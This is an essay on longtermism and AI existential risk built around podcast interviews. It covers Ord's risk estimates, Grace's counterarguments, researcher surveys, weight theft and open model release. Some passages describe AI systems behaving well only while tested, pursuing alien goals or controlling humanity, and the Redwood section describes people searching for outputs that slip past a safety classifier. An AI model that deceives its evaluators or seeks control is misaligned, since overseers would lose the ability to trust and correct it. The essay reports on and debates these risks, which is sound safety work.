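Longtermists more often reply that the risk won't stay the same. On this view, humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when it has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Once it gets through, the risk will fall and a very long future will become possible.

How much this helps depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it then falls. In the table, the risk is still 20 per cent and the cut is still one-tenth, but all centuries again have equal value.

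| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Gain if the risk then falls to 1% per century | Gain if it falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* |
| 10 | 0.36*v* | 2.8*v* |
| 20 | 0.13*v* | 0.39*v* |
| 50 | 0.10*v* | 0.10*v* |

If the danger ends with this century and the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, the cut in risk is worth 200 times as much as in Thorstad's original case. That advantage practically vanishes if the danger lasts for fifty centuries, because humanity is very unlikely to reach the safe period. The longtermist therefore has to assume that the danger will be short and that the later risk will be very low and stay low for a very long time.

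A risk of 0.1 per cent a century isn't absurd. Our species has survived asteroids and volcanoes for about 3,000 centuries, so natural risks are presumably no higher than that. But somebody would have to bring human-made risks down to the same level, and keep them there while people went on inventing things.

Karnofsky's essays describe one way this might happen. A civilisation spread over many star systems could survive the loss of any one planet, and one with permanently fixed values might never start a war with itself. But this requires AI to be both the main danger and the solution, within a fairly short time. Someone who thinks that likely can keep the longtermist case, but anyone who finds it only conceivable should multiply the gains in the table by a small probability, and will do better to base the argument on people alive now.

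### A clock for 10,000 years

People can care about the far future without doing any of this arithmetic. Nicholas Paul Brysiewicz, who had been on Narratives the previous November, works for the Long Now Foundation, whose best-known project is a mechanical clock designed to run for 10,000 years. In WILL's *The Clock of the Long Now*, founding member Stewart Brand says he hopes the clock will change how people think about time, much as photographs of Earth from space changed how they think about the environment.

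On another podcast, in *This Ten Thousand Year Moment*, Brysiewicz talked with Wilhite (2021) about institutions that last for generations and about finite and infinite games. The philosopher James Carse distinguished finite games, which people play to win, from infinite games, which they play to keep the game going. Extinction would end the infinite game, so Brysiewicz shares at least that fear with Karnofsky.

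They differ over what to do next. Brand's hopes for the clock don't depend on whether *r* is 0.2 or 0.002, but a donor can't use them to choose between a clock and a stockpile of vaccines, which an effective altruist would find maddening. Still, anyone who believes in a time of perils is counting on people to keep the risk low for thousands of years after it ends. Hardly any human institution has lasted even one thousand years, so somebody will have to work out how to build one that lasts that long.

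### Karnofsky after Narratives

Karnofsky moved the other way, towards a problem he thought was only years away. In March 2023 he took leave from Open Philanthropy to explore working directly on AI safety, as 80,000 Hours told its listeners that summer. The host also disclosed that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky favoured safety standards at the time, partly because people worried about different AI risks can agree on them. That December, in Newcomer's *Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy) with Casey Newton* (2023), he called for strong red lines that would force companies to halt work on models they could no longer contain.

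By 2025 he had joined Anthropic and was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules about which safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous. His old foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving that year.

He had also become more hopeful about what money and effort could achieve, which the three-factor comparison calls tractability. He had ended the 2021 essays with a "call to vigilance" because he didn't think he knew enough for a call to action. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he said the field now has plenty of concrete projects that need people to do them.

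Karnofsky's view of how companies might stop also seems to have shifted. In the same interview he argued that the AI race isn't a coordination failure, in which every company wants to stop but none dares to go first. If he is right, a company that stops alone can't expect its rivals to follow. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Karnofsky publicly defended the change. The argument is serious, but it is also very convenient for an AI company, and Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president.

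## Where did AI rank among the risks?

Karnofsky's forecasts made AI the most important development of the century. Many effective altruists also thought it the most dangerous, and the ranking they knew best came from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated the chance that each risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
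|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The total also covers natural disasters, other technologies and dangers nobody has thought of yet. The estimate for nuclear war is surprisingly low because the survivors of even a terrible war could probably rebuild.

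These numbers are Ord's judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could then be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics could therefore be the greater risk of the two, but nuclear war would stay well below both. For AI, Ord started from roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost everything within the century. If nearly all the danger comes from that case, his 1 in 10 implies about a 1 in 5 chance of disaster once such machines exist.

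The risks in the table have since started to overlap. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, an interview from November 2025, Ord discussed people using AI to make bioweapons or seize power, as well as AI in autonomous weapons. A pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help could go in either of his first two rows.

### Katja Grace's new minds

Katja Grace's September 2021 episode was the first on Narratives to put existential risk in its title. The show's description gives no probability or date from her. In a September 2022 interview posted on LessWrong, she explained how AI might do harm. She said that almost everything with goals and much power has so far been human, but advanced AI means making "something sort of like new alien minds". AI will also make a huge amount of thinking available, she said, and the "giant risk" is that much of it will go to the new minds and their goals instead of ours.

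Grace is also one of the better critics of this argument. The reading list for her Hear This Idea interview includes her essay from October 2022, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The usual case says that very capable AI systems will pursue goals, that most of those goals will be terrible for us, and that the systems will be powerful enough to get what they want. Grace found gaps at each step:

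- A useful AI system may have goals only in a loose sense, like an employee who tries to raise sales but wouldn't poison a competitor to do it.
- An AI system might learn human values closely enough. No programmer could write down what makes a face look human, yet image generators produce convincing faces.
- Cleverness isn't the same as power. People will have AI tools of their own, and a clever newcomer still needs money, allies and trust.

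She added that the same argument may imply that large companies would have wiped us out, which they haven't. A large company pursues profit, can do far more than any individual, and doesn't share all our values.

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks because companies consist of people, who can refuse orders and would die along with everybody else. The example of faces is a better objection, but it shows only that a system can learn what people recognize as good. The system might learn that perfectly and still pursue something else. The gaps Grace identifies are a reason to avoid near-certainty about doom, but they are easily compatible with a 10 per cent risk.

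She still thinks the danger is real. In May 2026 she recommended an audio version of her case by the NPR journalist Ben Bradford, saying she had long wanted more good short accounts of the risk but kept putting off writing one (Grace, 2026, *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*). She has argued for taking slowing down seriously. In an ordinary arms race, a country that stops building weapons may lose to one that doesn't. But if the first powerful AI system would kill everyone, including the people who built it, there is no prize for winning, and each company has a selfish reason to slow down. This argument works only on companies that believe the danger is high.

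### What AI researchers expected

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has also surveyed AI researchers. She ran the first survey with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and discussed it on the podcast AXRP. AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked them to suppose that such machines existed, and to divide 100 per cent probability among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

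| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | Even odds of such machines by | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date hardly changed over six years, then came forward by thirteen years over the following year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome didn't change.

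The researchers' 5 per cent assumed that the machines already existed, so the right comparison is with Ord's implied 20 per cent. By that measure, the typical researcher was about a quarter as worried as Ord, though 5 per cent is still an extraordinarily high risk for people to attribute to their own profession. Effective altruists sometimes compare it with Ord's 10 per cent instead and conclude that researchers are half as worried as he is.

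The researchers' predicted dates deserve less trust than their worry about AI. When AI Impacts asked some of the 2023 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the answer was 2116 instead of 2047. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. The researchers also gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch or write a song that sounds like a popular musician's, but AI systems could do both well before then.

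Between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace discussed these estimates and the respondents' opinions on slowing AI down. The respondents disagreed about whether slower progress would be better, though most wanted more safety research. About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited never answered, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Their expertise in building AI also doesn't make them experts on extinction.

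### Testing safety on stories

Buck Shlegeris was working on that kind of research when he came on the show in February 2022. Jarvis advertised a conversation about AI safety and how to seek out criticism, but didn't mention a forecast. Shlegeris had explained why he chose the problem in a talk to Stanford's effective altruism club in January 2020. He argued that human-level AI would be a huge event, that it might plausibly come soon and be the next huge event, and that people could do useful work on it in advance. Someone who rejected any one of these claims could sensibly work on pandemics instead.

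His organisation, Redwood Research, was then training a language model to continue stories without describing anyone getting hurt. A second model checked each continuation and blocked it if it seemed to describe an injury. People then looked for descriptions of injuries that the second model missed, and Redwood trained it on them. Redwood chose this task to practise making a particular failure extremely rare, not because anyone there was especially worried about violent fiction. It wanted the practice because a future AI system that behaved well 9,999 times out of 10,000 might do something disastrous the next time.

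An obvious objection is that a story generator isn't trying to fool anyone, while a much more capable system might notice that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. Shlegeris was plainly thinking about such systems too, since a few months later Clearer Thinking advertised a discussion with him of the skills "we probably really wish we had on the eve of deploying superintelligent AIs". Some people doubted at the time that researchers could learn much about far more capable models from experiments on existing ones. Such experiments are now the normal way to do alignment research, which supports his choice of method, but it is still unclear whether their lessons will apply to much more advanced models.

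### Should anyone be able to download the model?

Jeffrey Ladish, who discussed information security and alignment on the show that autumn, had studied nuclear war before turning to AI. In a 2020 essay he put the chance that even a full-scale nuclear exchange would cause human extinction below 1 per cent. If the chance of such a war this century were, for illustration, 10 per cent, the risk of extinction from it would be less than 1 in 1,000. That fits Ord's estimate and helps explain why someone who had studied nuclear war would move to AI.

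Ladish was concerned about the theft of AI models. A company may spend years and a fortune training a model, but the result is a file of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim argued that effective altruists should work on information security. Ladish was then on the security team at Anthropic. Commenters on the post doubted that an ordinary technology company could keep out a determined attacker, though they thought one might with extraordinary effort. They also pointed out that if nobody can secure the development of human-level AI, many alignment strategies become useless. For example, the leading company might plan to stop at the dangerous point and spend a year on tests, but a rival that had stolen the weights wouldn't have to wait.

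Emad Mostaque chose to give away Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights his company, Stability AI, published in August 2022. The next month he appeared on Narratives' *AI, Alignment and Stable Diffusion* (2022), with Doucet as co-host. The episode description lists AI ethics and alignment among the topics, though it mistakenly calls Stable Diffusion a language model. In October, on Jim O'Shaughnessy's *The Future of AI* (2022), he discussed how open AI might improve safety. O'Shaughnessy was a friendly interviewer, since he was executive chair of Stability AI's board.

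The case for openness is that outsiders can find faults a company would miss or hide, and that a few firms shouldn't control such a powerful technology. A Stanford researcher's work on the images behind Stable Diffusion supports the first point, since no outsider could have checked a closed company's images in the same way. In December 2023 he reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset that its makers had drawn on for training.

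The best reply is that a company can't take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, and anyone with a little programming knowledge could switch it off. An image generator can do limited damage, though some of it is nasty. But if a model could help somebody make a pathogen, one bad user might be enough, and publishing a correction wouldn't help. It seems reasonable to publish the weights of the first kind of model and withhold those of the second, but it's hard to tell which kind a model is before publishing it.

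Mostaque was also worried about AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario*, quoted him that May as saying that in the worst case AI "basically controls humanity", though he hoped it would find us "a bit boring". He and Ladish could agree that the danger was serious and still disagree about the file. There was soon an example of what worried Ladish. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for everyone.

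### Is stagnation the nearer danger?

Jarvis raised the strongest objection to this worry in *LLMs, Stagnation, and Alignment*, his early 2023 Narratives interview with the economist Eli Dourado. According to its description, the episode explains how alignment "can make the great stagnation worse". The great stagnation is the slow growth in productivity since the early 1970s, which Dourado wants to raise to at least 2 per cent a year. Jarvis argued that fear of AI might hold back one of the few parts of the economy that was still innovating. He compared the mood to apocalyptic Protestantism and called alignment a "somewhat more imaginary" problem than stagnation, though he thought people should work on it. Dourado agreed.

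About 60 million people die each year. For a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that caution delays it by two years. Because of the delay, 12 million more people would die, or 0.15 per cent of everyone alive. The delay is therefore justified if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.15 percentage points. Someone who accepts Ord's 10 per cent should accept the delay if it brings the risk below 9.85 per cent. Someone who thinks the whole risk is below 0.15 per cent should never accept it. Jarvis's objection therefore depends almost entirely on the risk being "imaginary".

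It is also hard to reconcile with Dourado's own forecast. He expected language models to transform media and advertising over the next five years, but to have a minimal effect on energy, transport and other industries that deal with physical things. He said media makes up only about 2 per cent of the economy, so even if AI doubled its output, the economy would grow by an extra 2 per cent only once. Dourado wants about that much productivity growth every year. If AI will add so little to growth, slowing it down would do little economic harm. The two positions are consistent only if AI could do much more once the government removed other obstacles. Dourado did believe this about medicine, where he thought AI could bring huge benefits that regulators would probably forbid for some time.

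Dourado attributed part of his caution to experience. When he discovered the web as a teenager, he expected it to change the world. It did, but it didn't produce the growth he had hoped for. Jarvis was struck by the contrast with Berkeley, where a well-known blogger had told him at a house party that AI would kill everyone within ten years (by about 2033). The blogger said he wasn't saving for retirement.

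Later events have supported some of what Dourado said. He predicted that language models would keep getting better. He also warned that rules about what models may say would draw them into the culture war, and suggested open models that people could run on their own devices. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and people now run open models on ordinary laptops.

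Dourado's impression of what the models were good for is now out of date. He had tried them a few times and found nothing that changed how he worked. Jarvis was more impressed, because ChatGPT had helped him finish some conference submissions in about fifteen minutes when he had expected them to take a day. Jarvis still asked whether the models might be a "parlor trick", which few people who write software would ask now.

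Dourado's main forecast remains undecided, because the five years run until early 2028. He proposed layoffs as the test. Word processors made companies more productive by replacing typists, he said, and until AI does something similar "we're not really getting more productive". But productivity can rise without layoffs. If ten consultants produce thirteen useful reports in the time ten used to take, their productivity has risen by 30 per cent. His better point was about whether the output is useful. If one person uses AI to turn three facts into a long application, and another uses it to turn the application back into three facts, they could have just exchanged the three facts.

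### AI's place among causes since 2022

80,000 Hours already ranked AI first among the problems on its list when Shlegeris and Karnofsky came on Narratives, and it has since given AI even more priority over the others. In March 2025 the organisation announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. It kept its pages on other problems, but its new work would mostly be about AI. Open Philanthropy renamed its programme on AI risks "Navigating Transformative AI" before changing its own name.

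That October, William MacAskill argued in his essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the whole movement should take on the transition to a world with human-level AI. He wanted it to address takeover by misaligned systems and other issues, including the possible welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. He didn't want effective altruists to drop global health or farm animals. GiveWell still directs donors to malaria nets and vitamin supplements.

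By the movement's own criteria, an effective altruist choosing a career today can't assume that AI still ranks first because it did in 2022. That year, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. A 2025 count by the researcher Stephen McAleese put the number at about 1,100. The two used different definitions, but taken at face value they make the field 2.75 times as large, so one more person adds 0.09 per cent to it instead of 0.25 per cent. For that person to do as much good as in 2022, importance multiplied by tractability must also have risen 2.75 times. It may well have, because AI is far more capable now and researchers can run experiments on systems that didn't exist then.
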